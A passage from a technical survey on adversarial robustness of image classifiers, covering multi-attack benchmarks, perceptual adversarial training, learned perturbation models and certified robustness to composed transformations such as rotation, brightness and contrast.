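These papers use different attacks and strengths, so their results are hard to compare. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) provides a common test for CIFAR-10. It evaluates 16 defended networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all. The types include norm-bounded noise, flow fields, colour functions, elastic distortion and attacks based on JPEG compression.

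Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the benchmark compares a network's accuracy under each attack with the best accuracy that any network could reach, which it estimates by training networks on that attack specifically. With acc for a network h's accuracy and acc* for the best, the competitiveness ratio is

$$\mathrm{CR}(h, P) = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

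Suppose specialised training reaches 50% accuracy under one attack and 20% under another, while the network being scored reaches 40% and 4%. Dividing the network's accuracy by the specialised accuracy gives ratios of 80% and 20%. The benchmark reports the average ratio, 50%, and the worst, 20%. It also measures how sharply accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty, because a network trained on L2 noise of up to 0.50 shouldn't lose most of its accuracy at 0.51.

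Dai and colleagues found that defences had made progress on average, but every network did worse than random guessing in the worst case. Random guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack because it ignores the image. The worst-case result partly reflects the range of attack strengths, because adding stronger attacks can only lower worst-case accuracy.

Later work only partly shows whether newer methods do better. Wang and colleagues compared CAS with four of the benchmark's entries, each on the same network design. CAS had a higher average ratio than one of them (61.9 compared with 58.7). It trailed the other three by 0.3 to 2.5 points, but used far less computation than two of those three. Wang and colleagues did not report worst-case ratios.

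The continual-training experiments of Dai and colleagues include a smaller worst-case test, with 12 attacks at one strength each. A network trained only on L-infinity noise averaged 48.7% accuracy but had a union accuracy of 1.3%. Adding the low-compute penalty based on random noise raised union accuracy to 8.4% when the noise was uniform, which was the best result in that test but still below random guessing. Gaussian noise gave a slightly higher average (52.1% compared with 51.6%) but a union accuracy of only 6.3%. These networks had trained on a single attack type, so the test measures how far robustness transfers, not what union training can achieve. The networks trained on all four attacks in the earlier tables mostly kept a union accuracy of about 30% or more, but against far fewer attacks than the benchmark uses.

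### Tests on composed attacks

The published tests of CAS, continual robust training and TaFD apply one attack to each image, and so does *MultiRobustBench*, which includes 180 attacks. Wang and colleagues list composed perturbations as a direction for future work.

Dai and colleagues discuss *CARBEN*, the benchmark for composed attacks. They object that its scores may not reflect robustness to multiple attacks, because its uniform rotations and colour shifts are weaker than StAdv and ReColorAdv, which have many more parameters to optimise. The objection is fair for single attacks, but a network that withstands each of the stronger attacks alone could still fail when an attacker combines weaker ones, as in the day-and-night example.

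Union accuracy is an upper limit on accuracy under composition. If an attacker could compose the four attacks in the continual-training experiment, each with its full budget, the network with the penalty and E-AT sampling would keep at most 34.9% accuracy, and the one trained from scratch with the maximum rule at most 37.4%, though the true figures could be much lower.

Composed perturbations could be especially difficult for TaFD. An image with a shifted hue and added noise has changed at both low and high frequencies, but the router must assign it to a single cluster, whose weights may never have been trained on the other kind of change.

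## Training on perceptual distances and learned models of change

GAT and union training both need a list of the changes an attacker might make. Other defences try to work without such a list. Some train against every change that is small by a measure of human perception, and others learn from example photographs how snow, haze or strong light alters a picture.

### A distance built from network activations

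Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, set out to train against all changes that people can't see. No program can compute that set, so they approximate it with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), a distance that Richard Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2018.

LPIPS runs two images through the same image network and compares the resulting activations, the numbers that each layer outputs. A layer's activations form a grid with a list of values at every position.

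1. Divide the list at each position by its L2 norm, so that every list has length 1.
2. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
3. Join the values from all the chosen layers into one long list, φ(x), and take the L2 distance between the two images' lists.

$$d(x_1, x_2) = \lVert \phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2) \rVert_2$$

Suppose the activations at one position are 3 and 4, which the first step turns into 0.6 and 0.8. If a change to the image makes the activations 4 and 3, the first step gives 0.8 and 0.6, which is a distance of 0.28 from the original pair. If the change instead doubles the original activations to 6 and 8, the distance is zero, because LPIPS ignores how strong the activations are overall.

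For a network with four compared layers, such as the ResNet-50 here, the distance can't exceed √8, or about 2.8, because two vectors of length 1 with no negative entries are at most √2 apart. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their main CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 0.5.

In a test of LPIPS against human vision, online workers saw an original image and an attacked one for a second each and said whether the two were the same. The test covered seven attacks at three strengths. The share of pairs that workers judged to be different had a correlation of 0.94 with the average LPIPS distance when LPIPS used activations from AlexNet, an older image network.

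However, changes within this budget are not always imperceptible. At an AlexNet distance of 0.5, people noticed a difference in 27% of pairs under the strongest attack, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs. The study also included no rotations or uniform shifts in hue or brightness, so it supports LPIPS mainly as a measure of fairly small changes.

### Attacking inside an LPIPS ball

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) keeps the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues but lets the attacker use any image within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. PGD doesn't transfer easily to this setting, because projecting an image back into an LPIPS ball has no simple formula. The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) of Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the ball:

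$$\max_{x'}\; L(F(x'), y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x', x) - \varepsilon\big)$$

Here L is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class. The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows in proportion to the distance outside it.

1. Add a little random noise to the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the whole expression with respect to the pixels and scale it to length 1.
3. Take a small trial step in that direction to measure how fast the LPIPS distance grows. If a step of 0.1 changes the distance by 0.05, the rate is 0.5.
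4. Move far enough to cover the planned LPIPS distance. To cover 0.2 at a rate of 0.5, the step must have length 0.4.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller steps.

The full attack runs this search five times. It starts with λ at 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever the result lies outside the ball. An approximate projection then pulls in any image still too far away. Training uses a faster version, Fast-LPA, which runs the search once while λ rises from 1 to 10 and skips the projection.

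Without the projection, some training images lie outside the ball. When Laidlaw and colleagues added the projection, the share of CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly under all four test attacks fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. Lowering the budget from 0.5 to 0.4 without projection reduced the share to 4.9%. They conclude that skipping the projection works like a larger budget. The range of attacks that PAT resists therefore depends on how far the training attacks move the images, as well as on the choice of distance.

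The network that measures the distance can be the classifier itself (PAT-self) or a separate, fixed AlexNet (PAT-AlexNet). With PAT-self, the set of images within a given budget changes as training changes the classifier's activations.

### Attacks absent from training

The table shows CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-50s. PAT used none of the four attacks during training, while the network in the third row was trained on all of them. The L2 budget is 1, twice the usual value.

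| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union of four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity noise | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| L2 noise | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Maximum rule | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| PAT-self | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT-AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

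PAT-self matches the maximum rule without training on any of the four attacks, and Laidlaw and colleagues report that PAT takes a quarter of the training time. This is good evidence that training on one broad set of changes can replace training on several narrow ones. PAT-AlexNet has higher union accuracy but loses another 11 points of clean accuracy. Its larger effective budget explains much of the difference. With a budget closer to PAT-self's, its union accuracy was only 16.7%.

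PAT-AlexNet also beat a network trained specifically on StAdv, which scored 53.9% under that attack. But when Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the perturbation limit used to train the specialised network, it reached 76.1%. PAT-AlexNet's advantage probably came from training on larger changes than the test used, and had little to do with perception.

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, PAT-self had 32.5% union accuracy against five attacks, compared with 12.3% for training on L2 noise. PAT-self's clean accuracy was 72.6%, while an ordinary network scored 89.1%.

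PAT doesn't make a network robust to every change inside a perceptual ball. LPA reduced the ImageNet-100 network's accuracy to 2.4% when AlexNet measured the distance, but accuracy stayed at 39.6% or higher when the attack used the network's own activations, with a budget meant to be comparable. What a person can see doesn't depend on which network measures the distance, so a defence that covered the imperceptible changes shouldn't depend this much on it either.

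Laidlaw and colleagues also tested random corruptions. They measured how much each corruption raised a network's error, as a fraction of how much it raised AlexNet's. The average on ImageNet-100 was 0.37 for PAT-self, 0.41 for training on L2 noise and 0.55 for ordinary training. On weather corruptions alone, however, the ordinary network did best, at 0.56, compared with 0.60 for PAT-self and 0.71 for L2 training. Yin and colleagues' account of low frequencies predicts this sort of weakness in the other two networks.

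### PAT under composed semantic attacks

Hsiung and colleagues ran CAA, their composite attack, on the CIFAR-10 networks PAT-self and PAT-AlexNet. PAT-self had 17.5% robust accuracy under the five semantic perturbations and 2.5% under the full attack, while PAT-AlexNet had 12.2% and 2.5%. Both did worse than the noise-trained network of Mądry and colleagues (21.3% and 3.7%), and under the semantic attack both did much worse than an ordinary network (44.2%). GAT-fs, which has nearly the same clean accuracy as PAT-self, had 66.6% and 21.8%.

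These are the success rates of the single attacks on the same networks:

| | Hue | Saturation | Rotation | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.4% | 1.4% | 8.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| PAT-self | 23.0% | 3.3% | 11.8% | 12.6% | 5.7% |
| PAT-AlexNet | 27.7% | 4.2% | 13.0% | 17.2% | 10.0% |

If the five single attacks acted independently on PAT-self, about 45% of images would survive all of them. Only 17.5% did, so the changes reinforce each other, as they do in noise-trained networks. Hsiung and colleagues found the same ranking with a different search that tuned all the strengths jointly. That attack fooled PAT-self on 50.9% of the images PAT-self had classified correctly, and the ordinary network on 30.9%.

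The most obvious reason is that PAT trains models against changes people can't see, and people can easily see a red car turn blue. A distance that matches human perception has to be large between those two pictures. PAT-self resists ReColorAdv fairly well, at 71.0%, but ReColorAdv limits how far each colour can move, while the hue attack can shift hues to any point on the colour wheel.

Enlarging the LPIPS ball until it contained full hue shifts would also let in images that no longer show the original object, as with a norm ball. LPIPS estimates how different two images look, but a defence against semantic changes must be based on whether the difference matters for the label.

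This explanation is plausible but untested. Neither group reports the LPIPS distance of the five semantic attacks, although anybody with the trained networks could compute it quickly. The explanation is also incomplete. If hue shifts fall outside the ball, that would explain why PAT doesn't protect against them, but not why PAT does worse than ordinary training. Whatever makes noise-trained networks more fragile under changes of brightness and colour may also affect PAT.

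### Learning a change from example images

Some visible changes, such as the effect of a snowstorm on a photograph of a street sign, can't be written as a formula the way a rotation can. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) train a network to make such changes and then train the classifier on the images it produces.

They write the change as a function G(x, δ), where x is the image and δ is a short list of numbers that controls the result, such as how heavily it snows. With Δ for the permitted values of δ, the classifier's training problem is

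$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(F(G(x,\delta)), y)\Big]$$

Noise is the special case G(x, δ) = x + δ. For rotation, δ is a single number, the angle. GAT also fits this formula, with a G that applies known transformations in sequence.

To learn an unknown G, Robey and colleagues collect two groups of images, such as signs in clear weather and signs in snow. The images need no labels, and the two groups needn't show the same signs. The researchers then train MUNIT, an existing system for translating images from one style to another. One part of MUNIT splits an image into its content and its conditions, and another rebuilds an image from the two. Keeping the content and swapping in new conditions gives the same sign in different snow. MUNIT learns to make its output resemble the real snowy images as a group. Eight numbers, each between 0 and 1, usually represent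 the conditions.

Robey and colleagues try three ways of choosing δ:

- Model-based adversarial training (MAT) follows the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, much as Comp-PGD does.
- Model-based robust training (MRT) draws several random values and keeps the most damaging.
- Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws several random values and trains on all of them.

In its published pseudocode, MRT searches only weakly for high-loss changes. It draws one δ for each image in a batch, adds up the losses, repeats this, and keeps the set of draws with the highest total. The sets have similar totals because high and low losses largely cancel within each one. Suppose each image's loss varies randomly around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. In a batch of 100 images, the highest-loss set out of ten would have an average loss of about 1.08, while picking the worst of ten draws separately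 for each image would give about 1.77. If the code follows the pseudocode, MRT is close to random sampling, which would explain why its results are usually close to MDA's.

The gradient search didn't reliably help either. On SVHN, Robey and colleagues trained on dark house numbers and tested on bright ones. An ordinary network scored 30.5%, MAT 52.2%, MDA 69.5% and MRT 70.9%. On bright photographs of German traffic signs, however, MAT did best, scoring 64.8% to MRT's 50.4%. The test images come from a fixed collection rather than an attacker, so varied training images may well be more useful than the hardest ones.

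The learned changes carry over to harsher conditions than those the model was trained on. In one experiment, Robey and colleagues learned a model of haze from pictures of traffic signs at severity 2 on a scale of 5. At severity 5, a classifier trained on the model's output scored 70.1%, while an ordinary network trained on labelled pictures at severity 2 scored 47.5%. For snow, the scores were 70.7% and 60.9%.

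### Two learned changes in sequence

Robey and colleagues also chain two learned models, G₁ and G₂, to prepare a classifier for two changes at once:

$$G(x,\delta) = G_1\big(G_2(x,\delta),\,\delta\big)$$

For SVHN, one model learned to raise brightness and the other to raise contrast, each from its own unlabelled images. The classifier then trained on labelled images with either low brightness or low contrast, and its test images had both high brightness and high contrast. Ordinary training gave 54.9% accuracy, and MDA with three random draws per image gave 67.2%. Four similar experiments used ImageNet images with artificial corruptions.

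| Dataset | Combined changes | Ordinary | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | higher brightness, higher contrast | 54.9% | 67.2% |
| ImageNet | higher brightness, lower contrast | 13.6% | 49.9% |
| ImageNet | higher brightness, snow | 53.3% | 58.3% |
| ImageNet | higher brightness, fog | 50.3% | 58.8% |
| ImageNet | lower contrast, fog | 8.4% | 23.2% |

Composed training can thus help a classifier even when no photographs showing both changes together are available. The gain varies widely, and the result can still be poor, as in the fifth row.

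None of these figures measures robust accuracy, because every network is tested on the same pictures. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), accordingly places the method in the part on distribution shifts (differences between training and test data) rather than the part on perturbations.

The composition is also narrower than that of Hsiung and colleagues. The same δ controls both models, so the trainer can't freely pair a large change in brightness with a small change in contrast. The order is fixed too. Giving each model its own δ would be a simple extension and would allow a search like CAA's.

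Another weakness is that the composed experiments compare MDA only with ordinary training. Brightness and contrast have well-known formulas, so a network could have been trained on random brightness and contrast changes to show whether learning them from data adds anything. In the separate ImageNet tests with one corruption at a time, Robey and colleagues also compared MDA with AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of standard image changes. Its accuracy was between 0.6% and 1.1% on three of the five corruptions. Guessing among the 50 classes would give 2%, so they probably made a mistake in training or testing that network.

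### When a learned set is good enough

A learned model of change can leave out real changes or produce images that no real change would. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (2020), Wong and Kolter define measurable conditions for assessing both risks.

They start from pairs of images, such as the same room under two kinds of light, and train a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses the difference between the original x and its changed version into a short code z, and its decoder g rebuilds the changed version from x and z. Training also keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so codes for typical changes lie near zero. The perturbation set is everything the decoder can make from codes up to a fixed length:

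$$S(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \lVert z\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

The first condition, the necessary subset property, requires S(x) to contain a close approximation of each real changed image. A set containing every possible image would meet this condition but be useless, so the second, the sufficient likelihood property, requires codes drawn at random from the permitted region to give the real changed images a high enough likelihood on average. Wong and Kolter proved that a conditional variational autoencoder can satisfy both conditions, with bounds that depend on how well the model is trained.

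The definition makes the inner attack easy because the attacker runs PGD on z instead of the pixels, and projects z back just by shortening it when it is too long. The unpaired images MUNIT uses are easier to collect than pairs, but pairs let a researcher check directly whether the set contains a given real change.

Neither condition guarantees that every image in S(x) keeps its label. Likelihood is an average over random codes, while an attacker looks for the most damaging code, which may lie in a part of the set where the decoder works badly. The set also covers only the kinds of change in the training pairs. If no pair combines a new light source with a tilted camera, neither condition ensures that the decoder will produce that combination.

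### A benchmark of unforeseen attacks

Testing whether a defence covers unforeseen changes requires attacks that its developers didn't train it on. Kang, Sun and colleagues built such a test in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). As Hsiung and colleagues describe it, the attacks include JPEG compression, fog, snow and Gabor noise, a pattern of fine stripes. Unlike in CIFAR-10-C, the attacker shapes the fog or snow to fool the network being tested. The benchmark compares a network's accuracy under each attack with that of networks trained on that attack, much as the competitiveness ratio in *MultiRobustBench* does.

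Laidlaw and colleagues cite this work as evidence that defences usually don't generalise well to unforeseen attacks, and they took the JPEG attack in their ImageNet-100 tests from it. PAT-self had 53.0% accuracy under that attack, slightly below the 56.6% from training on L2 noise and well below the 74.8% from training on the JPEG attack itself. Its main advantage over L2 training was under StAdv, where it had 51.3% accuracy and L2 training had 22.8%.

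Much of the result depends on which unforeseen attacks are tested. PAT does well on flow fields and limited recolouring, which its developers chose as examples of changes that people barely notice, but does badly on the large uniform changes that Hsiung and colleagues chose. Kang and colleagues' benchmark covers more kinds of change than either group's tests but, like *MultiRobustBench*, doesn't combine attacks on one image.

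## Proving robustness to composed transformations

A robustness proof covers every setting in the perturbation intervals. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while the accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound.

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be narrow. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, certified 82.4% of CIFAR-10 images against brightness offsets of up to 0.4 combined with contrast factors from 0.6 to 1.4. The same model was 85.8% accurate under their best attack. They tested 500 images, so another sample could move either figure by about three points.

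### Voting over random copies

TSS, short for transformation-specific smoothing, proves things about a vote instead of a single run of the network. It makes many copies of an image, changes each by a random amount, runs an ordinary base classifier on every copy, and returns the class that wins overall. With φ(x, ε) for the image x changed by a random amount ε, and p for the base classifier's class probabilities, the smoothed classifier is

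$$g(x) = \arg\max_y \; \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\,p(y \mid \phi(x,\varepsilon))\,\big]$$

Brightness is the easiest case. Suppose the random offsets follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If an attacker brightens the image by b, the total offsets follow the same bell curve centred on b. The two curves overlap, so most of the copies that the classifier could see after the attack are ones it could also have seen before. In the worst case, all the copies that fool the base classifier lie on the side that the attacker moves towards. Even then, a class with a share p_A of the votes keeps its majority as long as

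$$|b| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the area under the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.4, proving robustness to all offsets up to 0.4 requires 84.1% of the votes, which corresponds to one standard deviation.

Nobody can compute the exact vote share, because there are infinitely many possible offsets. For changes like brightness, Li and colleagues run the base classifier on 100,000 copies of each image and compute a lower bound on the true share, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high. Even when all 100,000 copies agree, the bound is only 99.993%, which certifies robustness only to changes of up to 3.8 standard deviations of the random offsets. On ImageNet, they therefore could not certify any images against shifts of up to 100 pixels when the random shifts had a standard deviation of 20 pixels, because 100 pixels is five standard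 deviations. With a standard deviation of 30 pixels, they certified 50.0% of images.

The base classifier must also classify randomly changed images correctly, so Li and colleagues train it on such images. Without this training, the votes are too divided for certification. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 0.0% against combined blur, shift, brightness and contrast changes, and one trained with AugMix had 0.4%, compared with 58.2% for TSS.

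### When two changes amount to one

The brightness proof works because the attacker's offset and the random offset merge into a single offset. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other parameter:

$$\phi(\phi(x,\alpha),\beta) = \phi(x,\gamma_\alpha(\beta))$$

The function γ, which gives the merged parameter, must be smooth and must map different values of β to different results. For brightness, γ adds the two offsets. For Gaussian blur, γ also adds the two parameters if each is the squared radius of its blur.

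Brightness followed by contrast is resolvable too, but the parameters don't simply add up. Write the pair as an offset b followed by multiplication by e^k. Applying (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂, b₂) gives

$$e^{k_2}\big(e^{k_1}(x+b_1)+b_2\big) = e^{k_1+k_2}\big(x + b_1 + e^{-k_1}b_2\big)$$

Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.5. Adding 0.1 and multiplying by 1.25 gives 0.75. Then adding 0.05 and multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.64. A single change with an offset of 0.1 + 0.05/1.25 = 0.14 and a factor of 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 gives the same value.

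The attacker's contrast factor therefore rescales the random offsets, which makes their bell curve wider or narrower as well as moving it. Li and colleagues handle this in two steps. They first bound how many votes the winning class could lose if only the width changed, which leaves a lower share p̃. They then treat the rest as an ordinary shift in two dimensions. With σ and τ for the standard deviations of k and b, the class wins if

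$$\sqrt{\Big(\frac{k}{\sigma}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{b}{e^{-k}\tau}\Big)^2} < \Phi^{-1}(\tilde p)$$

To cover a whole range of strengths, they use a slightly stricter version of this condition, which they need to check only at two extreme settings. If both standard deviations are 0.4, covering every offset up to 0.4 combined with every factor from 0.71 to 1.4 requires about 98% of the votes, compared with 84% for the offsets alone.

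Brightness and contrast changes can be applied in either order with the same result if the brightness offset is adjusted, so a certificate for one order can also cover the other. For example, a proof for brightness applied first, with offsets of up to 0.56 and contrast factors of at least 0.71, also covers every offset of up to 0.4 added after contrast. Certifying these two changes therefore doesn't require the search over orders that makes up much of CAA.

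This algebra fails when pixel values are clipped. If a pixel of 0.9 gains 0.2 and the software clips it to 1, subtracting 0.2 gives 0.8 instead of 0.9, and no single offset reproduces the combined effect of these steps on every pixel. Li and colleagues certify changes without clipping, while the attacks of Hsiung and colleagues clip, as does any program that saves an ordinary image file. So the certificates don't strictly cover altered images in which some pixels have been clipped to black or white.

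Li and colleagues didn't certify hue, though it should be easy to certify on its own. Two turns of the colour wheel add up to one turn, so hue is resolvable. If the random turns are spread evenly over the whole wheel, an attacker's turn doesn't change their distribution, so it can't change the result of an exact vote. The classifier would lose any accuracy that depends on hue, but the proof wouldn't require a margin of votes.

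### Rotation and interpolation

Rotation is not resolvable in practice, even though the angles add. Two turns of 15 degrees don't give the same image as one of 30, because software interpolates after each turn and so softens the picture twice. For example, shifting a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1 by half a pixel averages neighbours and gives 0, 0.5, 1. Another half-pixel shift gives 0.25, 0.75. A single shift by a whole pixel would have kept the edge sharp, and no other single shift gives both 0.25 and 0.75.

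TSS therefore takes the vote over copies of the image with added pixel noise instead of randomly rotated copies. Unlike rotations, pixel noise is additive, and the vote is provably stable inside an L2 ball around the image. A single ball big enough to hold all the rotated copies would be useless, so TSS places many small balls along the path the image follows as it rotates.

1. Choose closely spaced angles that cover the interval, and rotate the image to each.
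2. At each angle, take a vote over up to 10,000 noisy copies and compute the radius within which the result can't change.
3. Compute an upper bound on how far any image at an in-between angle can be from the nearest chosen one.
4. If this distance is smaller than every radius, and the correct class wins every vote, the proof is complete.

The third step must also account for the angles between the sampled ones, where the image could move further. Li and colleagues bound how fast the squared distance can change with the angle, using the differences between neighbouring pixels along each pixel's path. They then measure the distance at many intermediate angles and add a margin for any further change between those. In one CIFAR-10 setting, they used 556 angles for the votes and 200 finer steps within each gap. The finer steps need no votes, which saves most of the computation.

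The noise lowers accuracy a lot. For rotations on ImageNet, Li and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, half the full brightness range, and clean accuracy was 46.2%, versus 74.4% for an ordinary network. Even at this noise level, 10,000 unanimous votes give a radius of only 1.6, which allows an average change of about one level per colour value on an ImageNet picture.

TSS extends this method to rotation with brightness by adding a random offset to the noise in every copy. It can also cover a small amount of L2 noise from the attacker by adding the noise budget to the distance in the third step. The table gives the main results, with the lower of the accuracies under random and adaptive attacks in the last column.

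| Changes | Dataset | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±0.4 | CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 87.2% |
| | ImageNet | 70.0% | 70.4% |
| Brightness ±0.4, contrast ±40% | CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 85.8% |
| | ImageNet | 61.4% | 68.4% |
| Blur, shift up to 5 pixels, brightness ±0.1, contrast ±10% | CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 67.6% |
| Blur, shift up to 10 pixels, brightness ±0.2, contrast ±20% | ImageNet | 32.8% | 47.4% |
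| Rotation ±10° | CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 76.4% |
| Rotation ±30° | CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| | ImageNet | 30.4% | 37.8% |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±0.2 | CIFAR-10 | 61.4% | 68.2% |
| | ImageNet | 26.8% | 36.8% |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±0.2, L2 noise 0.05 | CIFAR-10 | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| | ImageNet | 26.6% | 36.4% |

Adding brightness changes to rotation lowers certified accuracy by only two to four percentage points. The benefit of TSS depends on which transformations are combined. Under rotation alone, an ordinary ImageNet network kept 37.0% accuracy, about the same as the TSS-smoothed network. When the attacker could also change brightness and add noise, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 14.0%.

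### Changes without a formula

TSS needs a separate derivation for each new kind of change, which is hard for effects such as zoom blur or pixelation. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a neural network to imitate the change and certify the imitation. One part of the network encodes the strength θ, another encodes the image, and a third turns the sum of the two codes into the changed image:

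$$\tau(\theta,x) = H\big(F_1(\theta) + F_2(x)\big)$$

Because the codes are added, part of the change behaves like a resolvable one. To cover the remainder, GSmooth adds extra random noise to the sum. The certified radius is the usual one for random strengths with standard deviation σ₁, except that 1/M replaces σ₁, where

$$M = \max\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{r^2}{\sigma_2^2}}$$

Here σ₂ is the standard deviation of the extra noise, and r measures how far the change is from being resolvable. If r is zero, the formula reduces to the standard result. With σ₁ = 0.25, σ₂ = 0.1 and r = 0.3, M is √(16 + 9) = 5, so the radius is a fifth smaller than for a resolvable change.

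GSmooth, a method by Hao and colleagues, certified 45.3% of CIFAR-10 images against pixelation, 44.6% against zoom blur, 39.7% against rotational blur and 25.0% against defocus blur. None of the methods they compared it with could certify robustness to these changes. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, GSmooth certified 65.6% of images, compared with 70.6% for TSS, which uses a bound designed for rotation.

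These certificates depend on M and on the imitation's error, both of which are hard to establish with certainty. M is a maximum over all strengths, and a numerical search could miss it just as an attack can miss the worst angle. Hao and colleagues prove that a small error in the imitation shrinks the radius only slightly, but their proof requires a limit on the error that holds throughout the certified range, and testing the imitation on examples can't guarantee one.

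*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) aims to prove robustness to compositions of any resolvable transformations without a new derivation for each. One example is gamma correction, which raises every pixel value to a power. It is resolvable because raising a value to the power 1.2 and then 1.5 is the same as raising it to the power 1.8.

One method bounds how fast the correct class's share of the vote can fall as the attacker's parameters move away from zero. The bound is based on the worst base classifier that would give the same share. To find it, the method draws many random copies of the image and measures how sharply the likelihood of each responds to a small change in the attacker's parameters. It then sorts the copies by this sensitivity and assigns votes to the correct class from the top of the list until the share matches. Adding up the bound along the path from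 zero shows whether the share can fall to one half.

On ImageNet, Korzh and colleagues certified 69% of images against brightness offsets of up to 0.4, compared with 68% for TSS and 67% for GSmooth in their tests. For shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction, they certified 49%, compared with 28% for TSS. But Li and colleagues report 50.0% for TSS on shifts of up to 100 pixels, a range that includes all of these, so differences in the noise level or the base network probably explain much of the gap. To handle more general transformations, Korzh and colleagues' method estimates the worst classifier from a finite sample, so its certificates are only as reliable as that estimate, whereas TSS uses exact formulas for the changes it covers.

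All three methods give probabilistic guarantees. At a 0.1% error rate per image, up to ten of every 10,000 certificates could be wrong. The guarantees also apply only to the exact vote, not to the base classifier alone. Each prediction therefore requires running the network many times, and there is a small chance that the sampled vote differs from the exact one.

### Bounding every pixel with straight lines

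Verification proves that the network itself gives the right answer, with no voting and no chance of error. In *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues at Airbus and the French research centre ONERA want this kind of guarantee for networks that detect runways as an aircraft lands. Their method, Super-DeepG, is a faster version of DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues published in 2019.

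As an image rotates, each pixel's value follows a complicated curve. DeepG encloses the curve between two straight lines. Suppose a pixel has the values 0.20, 0.50 and 0.60 at rotations of 0, 1 and 2 degrees. DeepG computes the lower line in three steps.

1. Fit a line below the sampled values, as close to them as possible on average. Here it is 0.20 + 0.20θ, which touches the first and last values and passes 0.10 below the middle one. The true curve may still dip below this line between the samples.
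2. Find a limit on how fast the gap between the curve and the line can change, say 0.4 per degree.
3. Cut the interval into pieces and measure the gap at the centre of each. With four pieces, no angle is more than 0.25 degrees from a centre. If the smallest gap at a centre is 0.02, the gap anywhere is at least 0.02 − 0.4 × 0.25 = −0.08. Lowering the line by 0.08, to 0.12 + 0.20θ, puts it safely below the whole curve.

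With 40 pieces instead of four, the allowance for angles between centres would shrink from 0.10 to 0.01. The upper line works the same way.

A verifier then propagates the lines through the network to bound every class score. A weighted sum of pixels lies between weighted sums of their lines, and the verifier also encloses each nonlinear step between straight lines. If the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bounds for all others, the network classifies the image correctly at every angle in the interval.

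Writing pixel values as linear functions of a parameter θ preserves information about how the pixels change together. Suppose one pixel is 0.2 + 0.2θ and its neighbour is 0.3 + 0.2θ, for θ from 0 to 2. The neighbour is always brighter by 0.1. A method that stores only ranges records 0.2 to 0.6 for the first pixel and 0.3 to 0.7 for the neighbour, which allows any difference from −0.3 to 0.5. This overestimate grows from layer to layer and can make the proof fail.

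DeepG is slow because its first step solves a separate optimisation problem for every pixel and its third step repeatedly splits the worst piece. Cohen and colleagues prove that the best line always touches at least one sampled value, so a formula can check all the candidates. They also use many equal pieces instead of repeated splitting. A graphics processor can then handle all pixels and pieces at once. The table compares the two methods on the first 100 test images and gives times per image.

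| Dataset and change | Clean | DeepG | Super-DeepG | DeepG time | Super-DeepG time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 98% | 98% | 98% | 211 s | 0.40 s |
| MNIST, shift ±1 pixel | 99% | 98% | 98% | 461 s | 1.3 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,390 s | 7.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248 s | 0.83 s |
| CIFAR-10, shearing ±2% | 72% | 69% | 69% | 278 s | 0.71 s |

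Super-DeepG's largest speed-up over DeepG is 526 times, for MNIST rotation. This partly reflects different hardware, because DeepG can't use a GPU and ran on a 20-core CPU. Super-DeepG could also handle a Tiny-ImageNet network, which DeepG couldn't, but it certified only 18% of images against rotations of up to 5 degrees, compared with the network's clean accuracy of 59%.

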